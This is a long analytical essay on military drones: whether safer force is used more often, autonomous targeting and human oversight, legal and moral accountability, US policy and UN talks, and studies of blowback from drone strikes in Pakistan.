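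Drones raised support for using force, most clearly when compared with ground troops. The gap between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller, and the purpose of the operation also mattered. In their book, Walsh and Schulzke describe the effects as important but nuanced.

The small gap makes sense. Americans have become used to air wars in which hardly any of their pilots die, so replacing pilots with drones prevents far fewer expected deaths than replacing an infantry battalion. If that is right, drones add most to the temptation to use force when the alternative is a ground raid. A survey can't show what a president would do, because participants don't have to live with the results and don't have a president's advisers, allies or classified information. But leaders do watch public opinion, so the finding supports one step in the argument that safer force is used more often.

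In *Wargame of Drones*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2022, Erik Lin-Greenberg studied decisions made after the shooting has started. He had national security professionals play through a crisis in which an opponent shot down an American aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Everything else was meant to stay the same. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint than those who lost a crewed aircraft. He checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases.

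Wargames involve few teams, so they are better for studying how people reason than for measuring the size of an effect. The reasoning here is simple. A crew's death creates a demand for revenge, while a surviving crew may need rescuing. A rescue can widen a war, as in April 2026, when one put about a hundred American troops on Iranian soil.

An earlier clash fits the pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike back but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed P-8 nearby, with about 35 people aboard, but chose not to. Both sides seem to have thought they could fight over a drone without starting a war.

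If nobody takes the loss of a drone very seriously, governments will send drones to more dangerous places and their enemies will shoot at them more readily. Drones could therefore lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's games deal with whether clashes escalate, and Walsh and Schulzke's surveys deal with whether they start, so their results are compatible.

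The record of real strikes is suggestive but hard to interpret. Gross gives the New America Foundation's counts for Pakistan.

| Year | American drone strikes in Pakistan |
|---|---|
| 2004–07 (total) | 10 |
| 2008 | 36 |
| 2009 | 54 |
| 2010 | 122 |
| 2011 | 73 |
| 2012 | 48 |
| 2013 | 27 |

Drones almost certainly made this campaign possible, since the United States would hardly have sent crewed bombers over an uneasy ally's territory 122 times in a year. The growth of the Predator fleet from ten aircraft in 2001 to more than 180 by 2007 probably helped too. But the strikes fell by more than three-quarters between 2010 and 2013, even though drones were no scarcer and their crews no less safe. Moral hazard can't explain that fall, which probably came from diplomatic pressure, tighter rules and a shortage of targets. This suggests that a government can restrain itself if it has other reasons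 to.

### How extra missions use up the savings

Total crew deaths can stay the same or rise even when each mission becomes safer. Suppose a pilotless helicopter carries one medic in place of a crew of four, and the risk to each person aboard is unchanged. Crew deaths per mission fall by three-quarters, but if commanders then fly four times as many missions, as many people die as before.

For strikes, the count of deaths has to include civilians. In a hypothetical case, crewed aircraft lose one crew member every 100 missions and kill one civilian every five missions, while drones lose no crew and, on an optimistic assumption, halve the risk to civilians per mission.

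| | Missions | Crew deaths | Civilian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Drones, same number of missions | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Drones, about twice as many | 2,100 | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Drones, three times as many | 3,000 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the number of missions stays the same, drones save 110 lives. At 2,100 missions they save none, and all the dead are civilians. Each strike would still meet Simpson and Müller's first condition, because it is safer for civilians than a crewed strike, but the campaign as a whole would fail it once the number of missions had more than doubled. Simpson and Müller take seriously the "threshold objection" that drones may make war too likely, and they say their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a just use of such weapons.

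The table does not count what the missions achieve. The 300 deaths might be justified if the extra 2,000 strikes stopped a massacre, but not if they mostly killed minor fighters who were soon replaced. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that drones are safer for civilians. If drones were no safer for them than crewed aircraft, they would stop saving lives on balance once missions rose by only 5%, to 1,050.

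### Easier interventions and easier rescues

Some philosophers think governments use force too seldom when strangers are in danger. In *Robot Guardians*, a 2013 essay, Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argued that drones could make humanitarian intervention more likely by removing the fear of casualties. For example, the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993 made Washington very reluctant to send troops anywhere in Africa, including Rwanda, where genocide killed at least half a million people the following spring.

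The logic is sound, as the row from 8 to 12 in the table of gains shows. It's less clear that drones could have stopped the killing in Rwanda. Much of it took place at close quarters, at roadblocks and in churches, and stopping it would have needed soldiers on the ground. A state that sends drones may also persuade itself that it has done enough. And governments can use cheaper force for bad causes as well as good ones, since a drone fleet that one president buys to prevent massacres will be available to the next president for other purposes.

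The same lowering of the threshold is much easier to welcome in rescue. Suppose 100 wounded soldiers lie where no ambulance can go, and half of them will die if left there. Suppose also that the enemy or an accident destroys one aircraft in six, half of them on the way in and half on the way out, and that a tenth of the patients who arrive die anyway. Assuming again that a crash kills half of those aboard, crewed helicopters would save about 33 of the soldiers and lose about 33 crew, so no sensible commander would send them. If drones flew instead, and every patient in a crash died, about 21 of the soldiers would die, compared with 50 if nobody were rescued.

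The extra flights save lives here because the person at risk is also the person who benefits. A wounded soldier who climbs into StarGate weighs the danger to himself against his chances of survival, while a family living next door to a drone strike has no choice about the risk.

Rescue drones could still encourage recklessness in a less obvious way. A commander who believes a drone can fetch his wounded may post soldiers farther forward or leave them there longer. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to measure because the positions near Kupiansk were cut off long before anyone sent the first drone for Konstiantyn.

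## Removing people from the decision to attack

A remote pilot is already out of the aircraft, so the duty to protect crews gives armed forces little reason to let software choose targets as well. They are moving toward this mainly because control links can be jammed, operators are in short supply and some attacks happen very quickly.

### Why remote control stops being enough

Jamming is the most pressing reason to automate attacks in Ukraine. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. It often loses contact with its pilot in that time, because the target's jammers are close and buildings or hills block the signal as the drone descends. Software that tracks a chosen vehicle through the camera can finish the flight without a link. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian drones at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised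 the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those are rough estimates, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies want the software.

The second shortage is of operators. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army with 1,000 pilots can fly at most 1,000 drones at once. One person could supervise ten drones that fly themselves, but each drone would get about a tenth of that person's attention.

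The third reason is speed, which matters most in defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away travelling at 900 metres a second, the crew has 28 seconds before it arrives. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can therefore detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but also that AI in targeting raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets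 autonomously.

Speed is a weaker argument for removing people from the decision when the target is a building, because buildings don't move. But planners can create time pressure by producing targets faster than people can check them. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify almost a thousand targets, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a *Washington Post* report. One officer checking them all in 24 hours would have had under 90 seconds for each, while a hundred officers dividing the work would have had more than two hours for each. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people did the checking.

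### One strike under three arrangements

Suppose a drone is looking for a truck that launches rockets. Its software recognises one at the edge of a town. A school bus is about to pull up beside the truck.

| | A person must approve | A person can only veto | A person set the task at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's decision | Whether to hit this truck | Whether to stop the attack on this truck | Whether to hit any truck of this type in the area before noon |
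| If the operator is distracted | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| If the link fails first | No attack | Depends on what the designers chose | Attack |
| Who could notice the bus | The operator | The operator, if there is time | Only the software, if its designers thought of buses |

The US military counts both the second and third arrangements as autonomous. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could step in. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular column of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". A commander who launches a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in an area is therefore using an autonomous weapon.

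How carefully operators check targets matters as much as whether they must approve each strike or can only veto it. Suppose the software flags 1,000 objects for attack as trucks, and 50 of them are something else. If operators have time to study every picture and catch 80% of the mistakes, ten wrong strikes go ahead. If they can only veto strikes and have time to study half the pictures, 30 go ahead at the same catch rate. With no review, all 50 do. But operators who must approve each strike and have got used to agreeing with the software might catch only 10% of the mistakes. Then 45 wrong strikes would go ahead, more than under the veto.

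### What a crew can do at the last moment

A laser-guided Hellfire missile can take half a minute to arrive, and until the last few seconds the sensor operator can steer it into empty ground by moving the laser.

The problem is that a crew cannot divert a missile in its last few seconds of flight. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, told *Der Spiegel* in 2012 that he saw a child walk round the corner of a house in Afghanistan about three seconds before his missile hit it. He could still have diverted the missile at seven seconds. When the crew asked whether they had killed a child, somebody watching elsewhere replied that it had been a dog. The story rests on Bryant's word, but his description of the missile's flight is accurate.

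The camera also limits what the crew can notice. Zooming in far enough to tell a child from an adult cuts out most of the street, and zooming out to see the street makes people look like dots. A crew watching for a truck to move has little reason to keep changing the view.

Operators also defer to machines. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name produced by Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed the report and said analysts examined each target independently.

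### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Keeping a person in the loop does not reliably prevent mistakes, as the American drone strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi shows. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and American forces had intelligence about another possible attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. American crews and analysts followed Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, for eight hours as he drove a white Corolla. They mistook the water containers in his car for explosives, and a Reaper fired a Hellfire missile as he arrived home. The strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

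That November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that he had found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but the team missed the child. General Said told reporters that the child was visible to someone looking for one but easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams share information better and include people whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

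The team had nearly everything that advocates of human control ask for, including hours of video, a commander's approval and the ability to abort. Two minutes was plenty of time to abort. The attack went wrong because everyone was looking for evidence of a bomb.

Software choosing its own targets would not necessarily have done better. If programmed to find a white Corolla, it would have found one too, probably sooner. But software that only looked for people near the target might have detected the child and warned the crew. If a crew misses 20% of bystanders and the software misses 30%, and their errors are independent, together they would miss only 6%. The gain would shrink if bad light or a wall hid the same people from both.

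### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should stand trial for the machine's act.

Sparrow argued that no one could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by such a machine. The designers built it to learn from experience, so they could not predict what it would do. The officer who launched it did not order the crime and could not control how the machine carried out the mission. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer, and if it could, its life might matter so much that there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in a soldier's place. Sparrow concluded that armies may not use these weapons,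 because he thought fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death.

Simpson and Müller reply with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them. He is responsible for their killings because he gave weapons to people who could not be trusted with them. In the same way, a commander who launches a machine that can't recognise surrender is responsible for what follows.

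They do accept a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to the required standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Weapons could have a standard too, perhaps no more than one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. If the regulators set the right standard, the engineers met it and the commander followed the rules, nobody would be to blame for the attack on that one civilian. The state might still owe the family compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a medicine it was right to sell.

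This answers Sparrow in principle, but the standard would be hard to enforce. Even if a weapon made no mistakes, it would take about 300 attacks to establish with the usual 95% confidence that its error rate was below 1%. Someone would have to find out who died in each attack, often behind enemy lines, and the enemy would meanwhile keep changing its camouflage and decoys. Armed forces also mostly test their own weapons, without the independent inspectors that bridges have.

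People can also be responsible for deaths without being punished for them. Nobody was punished for the deaths in Kabul, though everyone involved was known. A commander who launched an approved autonomous weapon in good faith would probably have at least as strong a defence. An accountability gap can therefore exist with people in the loop, but autonomy would widen it, because there would be fewer human decisions about the people killed for anyone to examine.

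### The dignity objection

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the particular case and judged that it justifies taking a life. A machine can match a figure against a pattern but cannot understand what it means to kill someone. If Asaro is right, greater accuracy would not be enough to justify letting machines make the decision, because people have a right not to have their deaths decided by a process that cannot judge whether killing them is justified.

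Critics reply that soldiers already kill without much thought for the victim. An artillery crew shelling a map reference does not consider the individuals there. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has pointed out that being gassed, burned or blown apart by a human enemy is hardly dignified. And if a machine halved the number of civilians killed, a villager might reasonably prefer the lower risk to knowing that a person had thought about her.

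Asaro's defenders can answer that the artillery crew at least decides to fire at that place at that time. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone into an area for three hours also makes a decision, and the two decisions differ mostly in how much the person deciding knows about who will be there. The objection is therefore a matter of degree, with almost no force against a gun that shoots down missiles, some against a drone that attacks trucks that look empty, and most against one that targets people by their shape or clothing.

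### Surrender, proportionality and Arkin's claim

In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to the Ukrainian drone above him that he wanted to surrender. The operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. The operators had to interpret improvised gestures, decide that he wasn't bluffing and change the mission. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, but soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands at drones and then go on fighting. A machine programmed to ignore the gesture would kill people who had the legal right to be spared.

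Proportionality is even harder to judge. The law forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". An attack expected to kill two civilians might be unlawful if the target is a lone sentry but lawful if it is a headquarters about to order an offensive. A drone's camera can't show how much military advantage destroying a target would bring.

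A commander could judge before launch whether the attack is justified and tell the drone to abort if it detects any civilians. The software would then only have to count civilians, which it may do well. This rule works in a desert or at sea, but it would rule out most attacks in towns if the commander kept to it. The commander's judgement could also go out of date during the flight, for example if the headquarters being targeted moved or a ceasefire began.

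The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. They don't need to shoot first to protect themselves, they don't get frightened or take revenge for a dead friend, and they can combine information from several sensors. A 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq supports his point about soldiers, as about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke the rules, and he wanted armies to hold back autonomous weapons until they could outperform people.

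The computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects machines to do worse than humans, because telling a fighter from a civilian often requires understanding what people are trying to do. Simpson and Müller leave that comparison open, and there is still no public body of combat results that would settle it. Arkin's strongest evidence concerns angry, frightened soldiers on patrol. The team in Kabul had no reason to fear for the aircraft, and it misidentified what it was looking at, a mistake software can also make. Arkin's governor also supports a more modest use of machines, since it could block a human's unlawful shots without choosing any targets itself.

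### What is known about autonomous attacks

The best-documented form of autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a target and the drone completes the attack on its own. Bondar found in 2025 that people still chose the targets. Under the American definitions, this is semi-autonomous, even if the pilot can do little once the link is lost.

Autonomous attacks are harder to confirm for drones that search for their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets by itself using a commercial computer module. The parts came from captured drones, so there is little doubt about the hardware, but the hardware does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target in any particular attack. Makers' demonstrations don't show who chooses targets in combat either. The Altius-700 that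 found and struck its own target in the 2026 US exercise did so on a range.

By September 2026 both sides in Ukraine were relying more and more on autonomous strike systems, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which summarises the *Washington Post* but gives no numbers. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that weapons with autonomous features have also raised concern in Sudan and the Middle East, though the amount of human oversight varies.

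The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further, describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This is plainly true of air defence and probably true of some attack drones. But public information often does not establish how much a person was involved in a given attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Video of an attack could look the same whether a pilot or the machine made the decision. Only the drone's records would settle the question, and armies don't release those.

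The targeting software used in Gaza and Iran is a separate matter because it proposes targets to people, who can then strike them with crewed aircraft. It can still leave those people with very little to decide.

### The American rules

The US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

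The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops get them. The officials must check, among other things, that a weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended area and time. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they fire only at equipment. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, such as a pilotless rescue helicopter.

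DefenseScoop (2023) reported that as of March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the review. Officials later indicated that reviews had begun but would not name the weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to its defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

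On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. No new version had surfaced by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June that a rushed rewrite could shorten testing or weaken operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon also wants to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

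Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The bill would also ban autonomous decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But it urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons, and the House version leaves far more to the department's discretion.

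The Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its principles for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on ten of the more than 300 projects. Officials on four of them said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

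### The talks in Geneva

The existing law on protecting civilians already covers autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether it is enough.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and restricts the rest. About 100 states, including Brazil, Austria, Ireland and Mexico, want some form of binding rules. Ukraine was also open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although it has more reason than most countries to want the weapons.

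Opponents of new rules include the United States, Russia, Israel and India. Their reasons differ, but they generally hold that existing law is adequate and that new rules could prohibit useful weapons before anyone knows what they can do. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. In a 2018 paper for the talks, American diplomats also argued, as Arkin does, that autonomy could protect civilians, for instance through more accurate weapons and munitions that disarm themselves. A state that expects its enemy to ignore a ban also has a reason not to sign one.

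The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed a non-binding text on what an international instrument might contain. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a ban, welcomed the text's statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But on the last day the American and Russian delegations had removed several provisions that would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, and a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, another summary of the *Washington Post*. They also removed references to traceability, which matters for Sparrow's problem because investigators can't assign responsibility for a choice they can't reconstruct.

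The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November. Russian procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

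Any of the 128 parties could still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Simpson and Müller cite that treaty as proof that states can give up a useful weapon. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack.

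## How people on the ground respond to unmanned aircraft

Armies that fight among civilians usually try to win their support, or "hearts and minds". Critics argue that strikes from unmanned aircraft hurt that effort by causing blowback, which is the hostility, recruitment or attacks that a military action provokes. They also argue that an army that sends machines to fetch the wounded loses the goodwill its doctors and helicopter crews would have earned by coming in person.

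Researchers have studied blowback for about fifteen years, mostly in Pakistan, and they disagree about it. Hardly anyone has tested the claim about rescue.

### How a strike could lead to new attacks

A strike causes new attacks through public anger only if people hear about it, blame somebody for it and think worse of whoever they blame. Some of them must then help or join militants, who must carry out attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

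Suppose a million people hear about a strike, 60% of them blame the United States, half of those become angrier with it, and one in a thousand of the angrier people joins a militant group. That makes 300 recruits, which is a lot for a militant group, but a poll of 2,000 people would probably include at most one of them. So polls that find widespread anger and interviews that find no recruits can both be right.

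In 2012, eight years after drone strikes in Pakistan began, only 55% of Pakistanis surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they had heard a lot or a little about drones, according to Butt (2019) in *Article Review 108*. Of those who had, 97% called the strikes a bad thing. In 2014, 66% of all respondents disapproved, 3% approved and most of the rest gave no answer. Pew weights its results because its samples have too many city dwellers, but weighting can't make up for places its interviewers did not visit, including the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where nearly all the strikes fell.

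Four other polls in the tribal areas between 2010 and 2017 found that 59% to 76% of respondents opposed drones. Support was between 22% and 29% in three of the polls and 6% in the fourth. Some respondents lived among armed militants, so they may not have felt safe praising the strikes.

The political scientist Aqil Shah got very different answers. His 2018 article in *International Security* drew on 167 interviews, which he could conduct in Pashto, the local language. He found no evidence that drones significantly affected militant recruitment, locally or nationally, and put more weight on forced recruitment and the Pakistani state's treatment of the region. In *The Washington Post* in 2016, he had reported that 79% of 147 people from North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed district, endorsed drones.

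Shah chose his interviewees for convenience, from people who had fled their homes. Families who fled the Taliban may be especially glad to see them bombed, and a man who joined the Taliban after a strike would probably not be among the interviewees. Butt thinks Shah was too hard on other people's polls, since his own sample had similar problems. Still, Shah's interviews are good evidence that a sizeable group of people under the drones supported them, which national polls could not have shown.

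Anger over drone strikes in Pakistan can be directed at the United States, the Pakistani government or the militants who attracted the drones. In *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), the economists Mahmood and Jetter examined the wording of articles in a leading English-language Pakistani newspaper and estimated that strikes made its coverage of the United States angrier, even in articles that did not mention drones. In the published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), they also found more positive emotion in articles about drones, so the response was polarised. However, English-language newspapers have a small, well-educated readership.

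### Drones and opinion of the United States

Butt argues that drones were a key driver of anti-Americanism in Pakistan. The table tests this by setting each of Pew's spring polls beside the number of strikes in the previous calendar year. (For 2013 it uses Butt's count of 26 strikes, one fewer than Gross gives.)

| Poll | Strikes in the previous year | Unfavourable view of the US | Favourable view |
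|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5 | 63% | 19% |
| 2009 | 36 | 68% | 16% |
| 2010 | 54 | 68% | 17% |
| 2011 | 122 | 73% | 12% |
| 2012 | 73 | 80% | 12% |
| 2013 | 48 | 72% | 11% |
| 2014 | 26 | 59% | 14% |

Drone strikes and Pakistani hostility to America tend to move together, with a correlation of about 0.68, but seven polls are too few to rule out coincidence. Hostility peaked after 2011, a year with 40% fewer strikes than 2010. In May 2011 American commandos flew into Pakistan by helicopter and killed Osama bin Laden. In November crewed NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at Salala, on the border, and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for seven months. Drones probably did some damage to America's reputation, but these polls can't separate it from the damage done by crewed aircraft.

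It is also hard to show that hostility produces militants. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, told a court that attacks would go on until the United States stopped its drone strikes and left Iraq and Afghanistan. Shah thinks Shahzad would have become a terrorist even without drones. Butt replies that nobody could meet such a strict standard of proof, since terrorists rarely have a single grievance. Shahzad's testimony suggests that drones can contribute to one man's decision, but one case can't show how many others there are.

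Butt and Shah also mean different things by blowback. Butt reads Shah as counting it only when strikes create more terrorists than they remove, while Butt counts any unintended harm. His main example is the Taliban's hunt for informers. Citing the journalist Steve Coll, he writes that Taliban gunmen killed hundreds of local leaders, known as maliks, and members of their families. By Butt's definition, those deaths are blowback even if they led nobody to join the Taliban, which seems right if the question is how the strikes harm the people living there.

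### Whether attacks rise or fall after strikes

James Igoe Walsh's 2013 review found fairly consistent evidence that drones had little effect on insurgent violence in either direction, according to KASU's *Study* (2013). Later studies have used better methods, and their results vary more.

*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) tracked militant attacks in the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. It controlled for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected the whole region in a given week. Districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike, nearly a quarter fewer. Violence also fell slightly in nearby areas, which suggests that militants were not moving their attacks there.

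The study treats the exact week of a strike as close to random, since clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule could delay it. It found no evidence that the effect lasted beyond that week. Militants who hid for a few days and then resumed their activities would produce the same result.

The news reports behind the data also have gaps. Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks on tribal elders in weeks with strikes, but their averages imply only about 22 such attacks in nearly five years. Coll's count of hundreds of dead covers a longer period, and one attack can kill several people. Even so, journalists probably missed many of the killings driven by fear of informers.

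Jaeger and Siddique (2011), in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, estimated the chance of a Taliban attack on each day from 2007 to 2010, given any drone strikes and attacks in the previous 21 days. In Pakistan the chance was 8.2 percentage points higher on the fifth day after a strike and 8.9 points lower on the thirteenth. They interpreted this as revenge in the first week, followed by deterrence or disruption in the second.

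When 21 days are tested separately, one or two are likely to look significant by chance. A joint test suggested that strikes did affect attacks in Pakistan, but the effect disappeared when the researchers grouped the data by week or month. One would expect this if revenge and deterrence roughly cancel out within two weeks. In Afghanistan, they found little effect on attacks, except for a fall in the monthly data. Jaeger and Siddique (2018) later extended the data to September 2011 and again found a stronger effect in Pakistan than in Afghanistan.

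*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) gives the most favourable estimate for drones. It estimates that the programme reduced insurgent attacks by about 9 to 13 a month in the area it covered, which had seen around 21 a month the year before. Losses of people and equipment could not fully explain the fall. Militants who feared being hit moved around less, stayed off their phones and stopped trusting one another.

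Anouk Rigterink, a political scientist, found the opposite for strikes on leaders, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*. She used descriptions of 379 strikes, 137 of them aimed at a particular leader, to compare what groups did after a strike killed their leader with what they did after a strike missed him. This is a good comparison because whether a strike hits or misses seems to be mostly luck. Groups that lost their leader carried out 48% to 70% more attacks in three of the next six months. Rigterink's preferred explanation is that new leaders struggled to control their men. That would be a kind of blowback, but it could happen even if all the local people approved of the strike.

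### Wind as a natural experiment

Mahmood and Jetter tried to solve a problem that affects most of this research. If American commanders strike when they expect an attack, strikes will appear to cause attacks. If they strike while militants are moving camp and are therefore easy to see but too busy to attack, strikes will appear to prevent attacks.

One study used wind to estimate how drone strikes in Waziristan affect terrorism. Drones fly less well in strong gusts, and gusts should not affect terrorism in any other way. The study compares attacks after calm and windy days and attributes the difference to the extra strikes on calm days. Suppose drones strike on 12% of calm days and 9% of windy ones, and calm days are followed by 0.12 more attacks on average. Dividing 0.12 by the three-point gap, 0.03, gives four extra attacks per strike.

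A 2019 study of all 420 American strikes from 2006 to 2016 estimated that drones had caused 16% of terrorist attacks in Pakistan and 2,964 deaths. The 2023 version raised this to as much as 19% and more than 3,000 deaths. The study also found that strikes led to more anti-American protests and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". Ordinary regressions on the same data showed no effect on attacks.

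The working paper's main estimate was that each strike caused more than four extra attacks *per day* over the following week. That is hard to believe, because 420 strikes would then have caused nearly 12,000 attacks, about as many as the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, lists for the whole country in those years. The 16% figure implies closer to four attacks per strike in total.

The link between wind and strikes may also be weak. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the published results, and three of their four extra checks supported the main findings. But when they compared days only within the same year, the link became much weaker. More than a quarter of the strikes took place in 2010. If 2010 was also a calm year, strikes would be more common in calm weather even if wind never grounded a drone.

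A weak link between wind and strikes makes the estimate unstable because the method divides by the size of that link. In the example, if the true gap between calm and windy days were one point instead of three, the same 0.12 would give 12 attacks per strike instead of 4. If there were no gap, the calculation would be impossible. The study is the most serious statistical evidence that strikes increased terrorism, but its estimate of the size of the effect is fragile.

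### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different times and places. Johnston and Sarbahi measured the week of the strike in the tribal areas and up to 150 kilometres away, whereas Mahmood and Jetter measured the following days and weeks across the country. In March 2009 gunmen attacked a police academy in Lahore, around 400 kilometres from Waziristan, and killed eighteen people. Baitullah Mehsud, who then led the Pakistani Taliban, said it was retaliation for drone strikes. Mahmood and Jetter's data would count an attack like that as violence following drone strikes, but Lahore is too far away to appear in Johnston and Sarbahi's. But Mehsud had an interest in blaming the Americans for an attack he might have carried out anyway.

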